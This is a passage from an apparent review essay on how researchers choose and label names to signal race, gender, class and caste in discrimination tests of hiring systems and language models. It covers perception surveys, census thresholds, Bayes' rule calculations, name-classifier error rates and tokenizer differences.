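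The remaining objection is that tests with invented people entrench popular beliefs about names, which is why Gautam and colleagues use the word "marginally". This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect, and they acknowledge that they did not survey the field systematically. The harm from such tests also seems small compared with that of a hiring system that rejects people because of their names. Testers can reduce it by reporting results for each name as well as each group, as the pain study does. In that study, one model, Gemma 3 12B, gave Greg Baker an average pain rating of 7.67 and Todd Walsh 7.77, though both names stand for White men. Its averages across all 16 names ran only from 7.67 to 7.83, so two names with the same label can differ by most of that range.

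A tester can even find fault with a system without labelling the names. An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, starts from the principle that a model's prediction should stay the same when only the name changes. A hiring system that prefers Greg to Todd on identical applications breaks that principle, whatever groups the two belong to. The tester needs group labels only to say who is likely to be harmed. That is often the main question for a regulator or a court, so the labels are hard to give up.

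### The cost of not measuring

Gautam and colleagues remind researchers that they can refuse to do a study, and say that harm to marginalised people is not acceptable collateral damage, even when the aim is fairness. The obvious reply is that discrimination goes on unseen if nobody tests for it. Without labelled names, for example, Mansfield and colleagues would not have found that Google's masking software missed Black girls' names far more often than White boys' names.

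This reply has less force against Gautam and colleagues than it first appears, because they do not ask anyone to give up tests with invented people. The dispute is about labelling real people. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, try to settle it by separating the legitimacy of a prediction from the validity of a measurement. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and a measurement valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. They hold that every prediction of someone's gender is illegitimate to some degree, but that a researcher who combines many predictions may still get a valid measure of a disparity between men and women.

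The argument relies on the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which disadvantages women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, including trans and non-binary people. An employer who rejects applications with women's names is reacting to the name without knowing how the applicant identifies, so labels for the gender a name suggests can capture that discrimination. The same labels do not help detect discrimination against non-binary applicants, and they add to the harm those applicants suffer.

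Dong and Wang answer the measurement objections one by one. Researchers need not force an ambiguous name into one category, because they can use the share itself. With 100 authors called Miaoran and a 60% share of women, the majority label gives 100 women, while the share gives the following:

estimated women = 100 × 0.60 = 60

The total is then about right if the 60% holds for authors as well as for the people in the table. But the method cannot show whether the women called Miaoran have fewer publications than the men, because it counts every Miaoran as the same mixture of genders. Dong and Wang suggest avoiding the confusion between identity and perception by using a narrower label, "perceived gender based on name", which researchers could check by asking people such as job recruiters. They grant that any system of categories shapes the results, but they say this is true of all research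 on discrimination and does not make its findings false.

They would still allow such labelling only where it brings a benefit that researchers cannot reasonably get another way, such as by asking people. A correct measurement that changes nothing may not count as a benefit. But they warn against declaring all such estimates invalid. When the US consumer finance regulator used estimates of borrowers' race to look for discrimination in car lending, its opponents attacked the statistics to weaken the agency.

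Gautam and colleagues agree with Dong and Wang that labelling real people does harm, and both would rather ask people how they identify. But Dong and Wang think that exposing discrimination against women can sometimes justify misgendering some of the people in the data, and Gautam and colleagues do not. Dong and Wang confine their case to gender, although they think much of it may apply to race.

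### What researchers have changed since 2024

Lutz and colleagues, who call names "potentially useful but ethically fraught", have taken up part of the argument. They cite it as their reason for using the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. instead of first names to signal gender in their name-based prompts. They kept surnames from US census data as signals of race, but the models occasionally treated surnames associated with Black Americans as French, and described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

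Other papers cite the objections but use names anyway. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) studies software that classifies real people by name. It accepts that every such tool assigns people categories they did not choose and that the practice needs justification, but it still classifies people this way.

Gautam has since extended the criticism to pronouns, which researchers also use to stand for gender. A popular test has software work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people such as a cashier and a customer. Of its 120 templates, 89 used forms like "he", 27 used forms like "his" and only four used forms like "him". Gautam and several co-authors wrote 120 templates for each form and filled them with four sets of pronouns to make 1,440 sentences. The largest model they tried, an older one called FLAN-T5-XXL, was right 96.3% of the time with forms like "he" and 78.6% of the time with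 forms like "him". The measured bias also changed between forms of the same pronoun, such as "him" and "his".

"He" and "him" indicate the same gender, so gender cannot explain that difference. The team suspects frequency is part of the reason, because "him" is only about half as common as "he" or "his" in the text that models learn from. Names differ in many more ways than two forms of a pronoun do, so a tester has even less reason to assume that the names on a list are interchangeable.

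## The case for treating a name as a signal and checking how it is perceived

An employer who opens Jamal Jones's résumé has only his name as a clue to his race, so any racial discrimination at this stage is a response to what the name suggests. Researchers who reason this way accept labelled name lists, but they want evidence that people who read a name associate it with the labelled group, as well as evidence that most people with the name belong to that group.

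For a long time, few researchers checked how their chosen names were perceived. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 field experiments since 1970 in which researchers had used names to signal race in applications or messages. In 17.5% of them, the researchers had first asked people what race the names suggested, and in 37.5%, they had reused Bertrand and Mullainathan's names or another well-known list.

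### Whether people read the names as intended

Gaddis recruited 7,881 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The 200 first names came from New York State birth records, which give the mother's race and education. Most of the mothers were White for 80 of the names and Hispanic for 40. The other 80 were Black names, and most of the mothers were Black for all but two of them. Each participant saw 20 names and typed the race or ethnicity that came to mind. Some saw only first names, while others saw the same names with a surname.

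| Surname shown | Black first names read as Black (%) | White first names read as White (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 87.3 |
| Common among Black Americans | 82.5 | 67.9 |
| Common among White Americans | 66.5 | 92.4 |
| Common among Hispanic Americans | Not reported | 17.8 |

The averages hide large differences between names. With a matching surname, more than 95% of participants read Jamal, Tanisha and DaShawn as Black, but fewer than 65% read Bria and Lyric that way. Black participants recognised more of the Black names (79.6%) than Asian participants did (67.7%), so the strength of the signal depends partly on who makes the decision.

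A name's share of Black bearers and the education of the mothers who chose it both helped to predict how people read it. Participants recognised 91.8% of the Black names in the lowest quarter for mothers' education, compared with 59.5% of those in the highest quarter. About 92% of the mothers who chose DaQuan were Black, as were about 92% of those who chose Jabari, so the two names would look interchangeable in a population table. But 56.8% of the mothers who chose Jabari had been to college, compared with 12.8% for DaQuan.

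The share of people who misread a name determines how far it shrinks the measured gap. If readers treat everyone they don't perceive as Black alike, the relation is:

measured gap = gap for applicants perceived as Black × (share who read the Black names as Black − share who read the White names as Black)

Suppose an employer calls back 4 fewer of every 100 applicants perceived as Black than of every 100 perceived as White, and 5% of readers perceive the White names as Black. If 95% of readers perceive the Black names as Black, the test would show a gap of 4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 3.6 percentage points. If only 60% do, the gap would be 2.2 points.

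A weak name signal may have affected the results of one hiring study. Three teams studied at about the same time how employers respond to Black and White applicants with degrees from for-profit colleges, and they reached quite different results on race. One team found no discrimination, but it had signalled race by pairing ordinary first names with surnames common among Black Americans. Such surnames are a weak signal, since only nine of the 1,000 most common American surnames belong mostly to Black people. The studies differed in other ways too, so the names are only one possible explanation.

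### Larger collections of rated names

Testers can now use published ratings instead of running such a survey themselves. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) published more than 44,000 ratings of 600 full names by 4,026 people. For each of four groups, they combined ten first names from Tzioumis's mortgage table with ten surnames from census data in every possible way. Another 200 names paired English first names with Asian surnames. Raters chose a race, an income band and a level of education for each name, and said whether the person was likely to be a US citizen.

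No name was read as the intended race by every rater. The most recognisable Black name was Lakisha Jackson, which 89.1% of raters read as Black. The figures for the most recognisable White and Asian names, Thomas Wagner and Wei Li, were 93.1% and 91%. The standard error for Lakisha Jackson is 4.6 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 98%, and small differences between names mean little. Crabtree and colleagues advise testers to use several names for each group, since a result from a single name may hold only for that name.

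Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, compiled one of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used. It has ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 26 social and personal traits for 336 first names. The trait ratings varied widely even among names that suggested the same race and gender. Two testers who each draw ten Black women's names from the list could therefore be testing the system with names that people perceive quite differently.

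### What else a name suggests

The best-documented extra signal is social class. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) combined five surveys with 11,530 respondents. People expected someone with a Black-associated name to have less education and a lower income than someone with a White- or Asian-associated name, and they placed Hispanic-associated names lower still. Three of the surveys asked about race first, which could have prompted stereotypes in later answers. But a fourth asked only about class, and its respondents ranked the three groups it covered (White, Black and Hispanic) in the same order.

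Stating a person's education does not remove the difference in perceived class. In the fifth survey, 1,858 people read that a named person had a high school degree, a bachelor's degree from a state university or a bachelor's degree from an Ivy League university. They placed people with Black names in a lower class at every level of education. The gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates but still statistically significant. Adding the same degree to every résumé therefore does not make the applicants appear equal in class.

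Checking names for perceived race can make the class problem worse. The names that people most reliably read as Black are the ones that less-educated mothers choose, so if a tester keeps only the most recognisable names, the Black names will also suggest a poorer background. People also infer race from education. In Barlow and Lahey's *What Race Is Lacey?* (2018), students were four times as likely to call a White name Black if they thought the mother was uneducated as they were if they thought she was highly educated.

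Not all Black names suggest the same class. In *Signaling Class*, Gaddis (2023) collected more than 82,000 ratings and found that the class of the parents who typically use a name strongly affects how people perceive Black names but only slightly affects how they perceive White names. A tester can therefore pick Black names that suggest a middle-class background, but those names signal race more weakly.

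Names suggest age too. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, had 830 people rate 228 first names, and their average guesses ran from 16 years for Cayden to about 66 for Deloris. Leroy was the only name that clearly suggested a Black person over 40. Bertrand and Mullainathan had taken all their names from babies born in the same few years, yet Johfre's participants thought the Black names belonged to significantly younger people (about 32 years old on average, compared with 38 for the White names).

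Birth records could not have prevented this, because people often misjudge the age of those who have a given name. For example, they think people named Anna or Catherine are younger than they really are. Age probably explains little of the gap in callbacks, since the résumés gave employers other clues to age. A one-sentence template has no such clues, so Johfre recommends stating the person's age. Bone and colleagues' graduation years provide similar information.

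Johfre's results also count against the strongest claims about class. The names differed only moderately in how likely people thought the parents were to have gone to college. But the differences followed race closely, with names that sounded Black scoring lower.

Hispanic and Asian names can also signal foreignness. In the 2023 ratings, people were about 20 percentage points less likely to think a person was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic rather than White. They more often thought a person with an Asian surname was a citizen if the first name was English rather than Asian. A model that screens requests for public benefits could therefore treat Hispanic names differently because it associates them with noncitizens. Asian names may also make comparisons by sex less reliable. Goh's *Are Brenda, Juanita, and Latoya More Feminine Than Jia and Neha?* found in three studies with 1,100 Americans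 that Chinese and Indian names signal gender less clearly than other groups' names.

### The condition that names break

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain that, in general, an experiment that changes one feature of an imagined situation reveals the effect of that feature only if people's beliefs about the background stay the same. For example, describing a country as a democracy in a survey also changes where people think it is, so their answers may be a response to its assumed location.

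In a test with names, the condition is that both lists produce the same beliefs about everything except race:

P(class, age, citizenship | name from list A) = P(class, age, citizenship | name from list B)

When the two sides differ, the result mixes several effects. In the simplest case, where the effects add up, it is:

measured gap = effect of perceived race + effect of perceived class + effect of perceived age + effect of perceived citizenship

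A term drops out if the lists match on that trait or if whoever makes the decision ignores it. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, argue that people often do ignore such traits. They reanalysed an experiment in which 6,951 emails went to US state legislators under 123 invented names. White legislators replied more often to White names. Butler and Homola then used voter records to measure the income, education, home value and turnout of real people with each first name. If the legislators had favoured constituents with money and votes, they would have replied more to the better-off names within each group. The correlations were −0.05 for White names, −0.31 for Black names and −0.01 for Latino names, and none was statistically significant. Bertrand and Mullainathan had also found little evidence that employers inferred class from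 names.

These measures, though, show how well off a name's bearers are, and a legislator who has never seen the records may imagine someone quite different. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, asked people what class the names suggested and ran their own experiment on state legislators. They found that low perceived status was related to reply rates, even among names of the same group. But they had ratings for only 12 names, all men's. Butler and Homola had many more names but a less suitable measure, so it is still unclear whether people respond to the class a name suggests. Neither result is much evidence about a language model, which may respond to class where a legislator does not.

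### Whether class belongs to the effect of race

Some researchers reply that a test should measure the mixture of race and class. Americans associate Black people with lower incomes, and an employer who turns down Lakisha because he assumes she is poor has still treated her worse because of her race. On this view, race is made up of several things, including class. A tester who removes the class difference misses part of the discrimination and may clear an employer who does real harm. Other researchers see the class signal as a flaw and look for names that match on class. Crabtree and colleagues describe both positions in the 2022 study and say neither is definitively correct.

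The reply is persuasive when the reader infers class from race, but it doesn't cover class signals that come from the particular name. Children named DaQuan and Jabari are equally likely to have Black mothers, so if a system rates Jabari higher, race can hardly explain the difference. A list of Black names like DaQuan would add that difference to the racial gap, while a list of names like Jabari would leave it out. The tester's choice of names then changes the result even if everyone agrees that class is part of race.

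The purpose of the test determines which result matters. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring system harms people named Lakisha can use the whole difference in outcomes between the names, whatever its cause. A developer who wants to repair the system needs to know whether it responds to race or to class, because a correction for one may not work for the other. Testers can find out by varying both, for example by pairing each Black and White name with both a poorer and a richer background.

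### Three authorities for a label

A tester can label a name using population records, people's ratings or a language model's own associations, and each source suits a different kind of test. Population records suit tests of masking software, where the harm does not depend on how anyone perceives the name. Perception matters more in tests of systems that judge people, but ratings from American survey participants may not match the associations of the model being tested.

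Törnberg used a text-embedding model to rank the most frequent names in the voter table. For each group, Törnberg averaged the model's numbers, or embeddings, for phrases such as "Arab person" and "East Asian given names". The next step was to compare each name with these averages using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The score for a name was:

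distinctiveness = similarity to the target group − highest similarity to any other group

Suppose a name has a similarity of 0.50 to the Black phrases and 0.42 to the next-closest group. Its score is the difference, 0.08. Another name has similarities of 0.55 and 0.53, for a score of 0.02. The first name ranks higher even though the second is closer to the Black phrases, because the second is almost as close to another group.

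This method needs no survey, and it works for groups that the official tables leave out, such as Arab Americans. It should also produce names that models recognise, so a finding of no gap is less likely to mean that the model missed the signal.

A test can become circular if the tester picks names for their strong associations in text and then reports that models have strong associations with them, because the selection method has produced part of the result. A name may lie close to "Black American community" because it often appears in writing about race, including writing full of stereotypes. Lakisha and Jamal are probably an extreme case, since they appear in so many discussions of discrimination.

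Törnberg's experiment is only partly circular. The embeddings came from a separate model, not from the 19 under test, although models generally learn from similar text. Choosing names for their link to a group also does not determine whether a model will call people with those names hireable, and the models favoured the minority names when judging hireability. So even if the method enlarged the gaps, it probably did not decide their direction.

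Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, used embeddings to choose names for a much wider range of groups. They started with about 35,000 first names already labelled by ethnicity and gender, and used a program to cluster names with similar embeddings. From clusters in which more than half the names shared a label, they drew ten names for each of 40 groups, such as Japanese women and Arab men. This standard is loose, because almost half the names in a cluster could have other labels. The list also has no group for African Americans, so it cannot replace the American lists.

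A tester can avoid most of the circularity by first choosing names from population records and then asking people how they perceive those names. Because the perception check plays no part in choosing the names, it can reveal a bad list.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checks how its names are perceived. The test gives language models invented profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage, and changes only the name, which signals one of three racial groups and one of two sexes. The check recovered the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class that the names suggested varied with race. The researchers therefore treat any gap between groups as a response to everything the name suggests. In hiring, wherever they found a reliable difference between groups, profiles with White men's names received the lowest scores, by a small margin. The models may have favoured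 the other applicants because of their race or because they seemed to come from poorer backgrounds, and the test cannot separate these explanations with the names it uses.

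## How reliably a name points to a group

The name-to-group association is the share of people with a particular name who belong to a particular group. It can be high even when only a small share of the group has the name. More than 87% of Americans with the surname Washington were Black in 2010, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), but very few Black Americans have that surname.

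Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, call the two properties distinctiveness and commonness:

distinctiveness = P(group | name)

commonness = P(name | group)

Distinctive names give a tester correct labels, but how common those names are determines how much of the group the result covers. A short list of surnames can cover a much larger share of Hispanic Americans than of White Americans. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 14.2% of Hispanic Americans have one of the ten surnames most common in their group, compared with 4.4% of White Americans.

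Chasalow and colleagues measured both properties for whole lists of surnames. For each group, they took the surnames in the 2020 census for which at least 30% of bearers belong to that group, and kept the 1,000 whose frequency in the group most exceeded their frequency in the whole population. They compared the lists with a sample of a million registered voters in Florida, where voters state their own race.

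| List | Group members with a listed surname (%) | People with a listed surname who belong to the group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 28 | 79 |
| Black | 33 | 46 |
| Hispanic | 50 | 82 |
| Asian | 42 | 64 |

Fewer than half of the Florida voters with a surname on the Black list are Black. The researchers, who wanted to estimate probabilities for real voters, used a threshold of 30%. Someone running a name-substitution test would set a higher one. But when the researchers raised the threshold, the Black list covered fewer Black voters, while the other three lists hardly changed.

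They also had a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, write a list of surnames for each group. Its Black list covered 53% of Black voters, but only 25% of the people with those surnames were Black. Its Asian list covered 39% of Asian voters, and only 17% of the people with those surnames were Asian, both lower than for the census list. It included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. A tester who asks a chatbot for typical Asian surnames may get a similar list of plausible names that mostly belong to people who aren't Asian.

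### The effect of group sizes

The share of a name's bearers who are Black depends on how many Black people live in a place, as well as on what parents there call their children. Bayes' rule combines the two. For a population of only Black and White people, it is:

P(Black | name) = P(name | Black) × P(Black) ÷ [P(name | Black) × P(Black) + P(name | White) × P(White)]

Suppose 8 in 10,000 Black people and 1 in 10,000 White people have a certain name. In a country that is 13% Black and 60% White, ignoring everyone else, the result is:

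(0.0008 × 0.13) ÷ (0.0008 × 0.13 + 0.0001 × 0.60) ≈ 63%

If Black parents choose a name eight times as often as White parents, then in a city with equal numbers of Black and White residents, about 89% of people with that name are Black (8 ÷ (8 + 1)). With a 75% threshold, the name would go on a list made from the city's records but not on one made from national records, even though parents in each group choose it at the same rate in both places.

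Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this problem by ranking names according to the ratio of their frequencies in the two groups, which is 8 to 1 in both the city and the country. But a name can have a high ratio even if most people with that name belong to the larger group.

The 1900 US census provides an extreme case. Chasalow and colleagues asked a language model for Chinese surnames as they were spelled in American records of the time, and dropped any that also appeared on their lists for other groups. About 55% of the Chinese residents in the census had a listed surname, but only 19% of the people with a listed surname were Chinese. These figures imply that only about one in 280 of the other residents had a listed surname. But there were more than 75 million other residents, so those with a listed surname outnumbered the Chinese residents with one by four to one.

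The same effect distorts any table whose source has a different racial mix from the population, as the mortgage data do. To correct this, *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* multiplies each group's count for a name by the ratio of the group's census total to its mortgage total, then recalculates the shares. Suppose a name has 20 Black and 10 White applicants, so 67% are Black. If the ratios are 1.5 for Black people and 0.75 for White people, the counts become 30 and 7.5, the Black share rises to 80%, and the name passes a 75% threshold.

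This corrects the size of each group but not which of its members are in the data. Gaddis found that less-educated mothers are more likely to choose distinctively Black names. Their children are probably less likely to apply for a mortgage, so the corrected table would still understate how many Black Americans have these names.

### From listed names to the whole group

A 30-point gap in error rates between names shrinks to a 3-point gap between groups if only a tenth of one group's members have the harder names and everyone else's names are equally easy. A tester who has tried only the distinctive names doesn't know the error rate for the group's other names, and so can conclude very little about the group. If a list covers 33% of a group, as the Black surname list does in Florida, and the software has a 30% error rate on the listed names, the group's average error rate could be anywhere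 from about 10%, if the software never failed on the other names, to about 77%, if it always did.

Testers can narrow this range by including common names. The tables give the number of Black bearers of names such as Michael, so a tester can weight the error rate for each name by the share of the group that has it:

group average = sum over all names of P(name | group) × error rate for the name

For software that detects names, this weighted average of name effects comes close to what the group experiences, apart from names too rare to appear in the tables. It captures less of what happens in hiring, because real applications may contain other signs of race. A system given only a name must treat a Black applicant called Michael and a White applicant called Michael alike, but a system that also receives those other signs may treat them differently.

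### Who drops out at a threshold

To pass a 75% threshold, a name must have at least three bearers in the group for every bearer outside it. The smaller the group, the more distinctive the name has to be. Compared with its frequency among everyone else, its frequency in the group must be higher by this factor:

required ratio = 3 × (1 − group's share of the population) ÷ group's share of the population

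The table applies the formula to the 2020 population shares in Dasanaike and Imai (2026), *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*.

| Group | Share of US population (%) | Required ratio at a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| White | 57.8 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 18.7 | 13 |
| Black | 12.1 | 22 |
| Asian | 5.9 | 48 |
| Two or more races | 4.1 | 70 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.7 | About 430 |

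Under the same threshold, a White-associated name needs to be only about twice as common among White people as among everyone else, while a Black-associated name must be 22 times as common among Black people. The White list can therefore contain ordinary names that many Black Americans also have, so a test that compares the two lists is partly comparing distinctive names with ordinary ones.

These ratios help explain why Mansfield and colleagues found only 21 Black-associated names in the mortgage table, and none for Indigenous people or people of two or more races, who together made up about 1% of the applicants. People of two or more races are also harder to identify by name because their parents can choose names from several communities and have little reason to share a distinct set. Many Asian names still meet the high ratio required because they come from languages that few other Americans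 use for names.

A lower threshold does not necessarily keep a group in a study. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) required only that more than half of a name's bearers belong to one group, but also that the name have more than 1,000 bearers in the voter table that Rosenman and colleagues compiled. Fewer than 15 Asian names met both conditions, so the study left Asian people out. Mansfield and colleagues had compared 441 Asian and Pacific Islander names using a stricter threshold, but with a different table and a much lower minimum count. A minimum count removes Asian names because many of them are rare in the United States, while a share threshold mostly removes Black names because Black and White Americans often have the same names.

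The census tables also include only names with at least 100 bearers. They cover the surnames of about 90% of US residents, but coverage varies by group. Dasanaike and Imai checked the surname table against voter files from Florida and North Carolina and found that it lacked the names of 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6–11% of White voters.

The group with the fewest usable names can also limit what a tester learns about the others. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) tested software that removes names from medical records and compared names of similar popularity. The most popular names in the country were all associated with White people, so the researchers could not compare racial groups at that level. At medium popularity, they found only 20 names used mainly by Black men in the 2000s, so they limited every list to 20 names, even for groups with many more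 to choose from.

| Test | Rule for putting a name on a list | Effect on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and colleagues | More than 75% of bearers | 21 Black names; no Indigenous or multiracial names |
| *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* | More than 50% of bearers, and more than 1,000 bearers | No Asian list |
| *In the Name of Fairness* | A margin of more than 10% for one group, with matched popularity | 20 names on every list |

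### Checking names against people's own answers

A survey of social scientists that Gautam and colleagues discuss shows that names indicate some people's identities more reliably than others'. For *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (2023), Lockhart, King and Munsch emailed almost 140,000 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 (14%) responded. The researchers compared the respondents' answers about gender, race and ethnicity with the guesses of eight programs that classify people by name, four for gender and four for race or ethnicity.

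The most popular program for inferring gender from names, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of the authors overall. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and was wrong for 57% of transgender scholars and every non-binary scholar. Among Chinese scholars, it misgendered 43% of the women and 13% of the men.

For race and ethnicity, the best program was wrong 14% of the time, under a generous scoring rule that counted a guess as correct if it matched any label the person had chosen. It still misclassified 55% to 80% of scholars in each of four groups: Black, Middle Eastern or North African, Filipino, and self-described "Other". Its error rate was below 10% for White, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars. The overall error rate was much lower than the rates for the four worst-classified groups mainly because more than 13,500 of the scholars were White and only 536 were Black.

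Lockhart and colleagues argue that better software or more data would not remove these differences, because many names carry too little information. They trace the overlap between Black and White names in the United States to the history of slavery. For gender, large differences between groups remained even when the researchers kept only the guesses a program made with at least 99% confidence.

These error rates measure how often the names of people in a given group fail to reveal their identity. They are therefore evidence about how many members of a group have recognisable names, but they do not measure what share of people called Jamal are Black.

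The results for Filipino scholars point to a weakness in Asian name lists. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames, so an "Asian" list of names such as Wei Zhang leaves them out while seeming to represent them. This part of the survey included only 73 Filipino scholars, so their error rate is imprecise, but the gap between their rate and that of Chinese scholars is too wide to be due to chance.

People who marry may also take a surname associated with a different group, and a surname table cannot distinguish them from their spouse's relatives. Among the people whose race the program got wrong, 15% of the women and 7% of the men had published under more than one surname.

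Social scientists who publish in English are an unusual population, and those who answered the survey may differ from those who didn't. Lockhart and colleagues expect the overall error rates to change with the mix of people, but think the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, will change less. A more recent study, *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026), supports the second expectation. It tested three programs that infer gender from names on 11,999 marathon runners from 137 countries, whose gender the organisers had published. The most accurate program failed on 0.4% of European runners, 12.8% of Asian runners and 23.3% of Chinese runners.

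When Sebo and colleagues accepted only guesses with at least 90% confidence, the share of the program's labels that were wrong fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners were left without a label.

### Names that change, and names for everyone

A name's association with a group can change because parents' tastes change. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* points out that some names that were once typically male are now female or unisex. Suppose a name went to 9,000 boys and 1,000 girls in one generation, and to 1,000 boys and 9,000 girls two generations later. The name is 90% one sex in each generation, but a table that pools both generations shows it as 50% male, so it fails any threshold above 50%. The Social Security data list births by year, so testers who label names by sex can avoid this problem by counting only the years when the imagined person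 could have been born.

Baby names are a poor guide to adults' names. The U.S. Census Bureau compared the most popular names of babies born in 2020 with those of the whole population that year and found little overlap.

Migration changes the share of people with a given name who belong to each group, even if tastes in names stay the same. Almost all of the surnames that grew fastest between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian. The exception was Ali, which is common in South Asia, East Africa and the Middle East. The 2020 census definitions class people from those regions as Asian, Black and White respectively, so the racial association of Ali depends on where recent immigrants have come from. A share that was correct when the Census Bureau published its 2010 table may be wrong now.

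Most American first names still clearly indicate one sex. In the New York birth records, 99% of the names passed the 90% threshold that Mansfield and colleagues set for gender. But Harley, Emerson and Quinn, which are among the country's 1,000 most common names, are split almost equally between men and women, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Gautam and colleagues report that gender-neutral names are becoming more popular in the United States and Israel.

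How a test classifies gender-neutral names depends on the threshold it uses. A name whose bearers are 51% women counts as a woman's name under a simple majority rule, although it gives almost no information about a bearer's gender. A 90% threshold excludes that name, which gives a cleaner contrast between men and women. But many gender-nonconforming people choose gender-neutral names, so a strict threshold removes the names most likely to represent them.

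### Names outside the United States

American lists do not transfer well to other countries, partly because group sizes differ. The name Garcia helps distinguish Hispanic people from others in the United States, but it is of little use for this in Mexico, where nearly everyone is Hispanic. A name may also indicate a language but not a country. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* tested a commercial program that guesses people's origins from their names. The program recognised most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names, did poorly with Nepalese and Tanzanian ones, and failed completely for some countries, most of them in Latin America. This failure is unsurprising because Spanish-speaking countries share many names.

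The bigger difficulty is that the groups themselves are different. Even among the scholars who answered Lockhart and colleagues' survey, 5.9% rejected the American categories and described their race or ethnicity in their own words.

In India, a test might need to signal caste, and how well names do so varies by state. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) compared land records from Bihar with lists of elected village heads in Rajasthan, both of which give names and caste categories. Names in Bihar often include a caste surname. Paswan, Chamar and Dusadh, for example, belong to Scheduled Castes, the official term for historically disadvantaged Dalit communities. Language models usually identify the caste category correctly from such surnames, and *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives an accuracy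 of 93.3% for Scheduled Castes in Bihar. Names in Rajasthan have fewer consistent signs of caste, so a tester could make a usable list of Scheduled Caste names for Bihar, but a similar list for Rajasthan would give a weak signal.

Indian names do not always fit a template with slots for a first name and a surname. Depending on the state, a name may contain a hereditary surname, a village, a father's name or a clan. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) uses a language model to pick out the surname, then looks for the closest match in the People of India database, which links surnames to castes. A tester could also use the database to find surnames for a particular caste, but would still need to check that local readers recognise them.

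Lebanon's politics are organised around religious sects, which no American name table covers. Chasalow and colleagues had a language model list names for each sect, and compared the results with the 2018 voter registry, which records each voter's sect. Combined with information about where people live, the lists gave accurate probabilities of belonging to each sect. That is encouraging for countries without name tables, but a name in a test sentence usually comes without an address, so the lists alone would be a weaker signal. In the Indonesian regency of Indramayu, a name can indicate how religious a family is. Lockhart and colleagues describe a research team that measured religiosity there by whether parents chose Javanese, Indonesian or Arabic names, but doubt that the method would work in many other places.

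In 2025, Shi and Tong published a table of Chinese given names by gender, using records of about 30 million people who held shares in companies registered in China up to 2018. According to *Who Gets Counted?*, the table groups the names into 96,797 forms written in Pinyin, the standard way of spelling Chinese in Roman letters. Shareholders are not typical of the whole population, so the gender proportions may be somewhat inaccurate.

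Pinyin also discards information about gender. The masculine name 张伟 and the feminine name 张薇 both become "Zhang Wei" when written without tone marks. Testers working in English therefore have to rely on Pinyin names that belong mostly to one gender. In a Chinese-language test, they can keep the characters, which preserve much of the information about gender.

In some places, no table of names could help. Gautam and colleagues note that the Chuukese people of Micronesia traditionally give each child a unique name. Because each name has only one bearer, its association with that person's group is always 100%, but the name does not help predict anyone else's group.

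## Length, rarity and other properties of names that can pass for group effects

Two lists of correctly labelled names can differ in ways that have little to do with race or sex. The names on one list may be shorter, rarer in the text that a model learned from, or more likely to double as ordinary words. If a system handles such names badly, the result looks like a gap between groups.

### How a language model reads a name

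Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers fill this vocabulary mostly with letter sequences that are frequent in their data, so common names are often single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example of Emily, which may be one token, and Emilee, which may become "Emi" and "lee".

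Researchers ran almost 500,000 American first names, most of them from Florida's voter register, through the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 23,095 names were single tokens for at least one model, and 4,052 for all 12. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear racial and gender association, about 47% of the White names and 46% of the Asian names were single tokens for at least one model, compared with 18% of the Black names. The figure was 65% for White men's names and 12% for Black women's names, so a test that compares these two groups also compares names that are mostly single tokens with names that are mostly split into several.

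Part of the difference arises because the groups' names differ in length and in how many people have them. The odds that a name is a single token are the share of names that are single tokens divided by the share that are not:

Black names: 0.176 ÷ 0.824 ≈ 0.21

White names: 0.472 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 0.89

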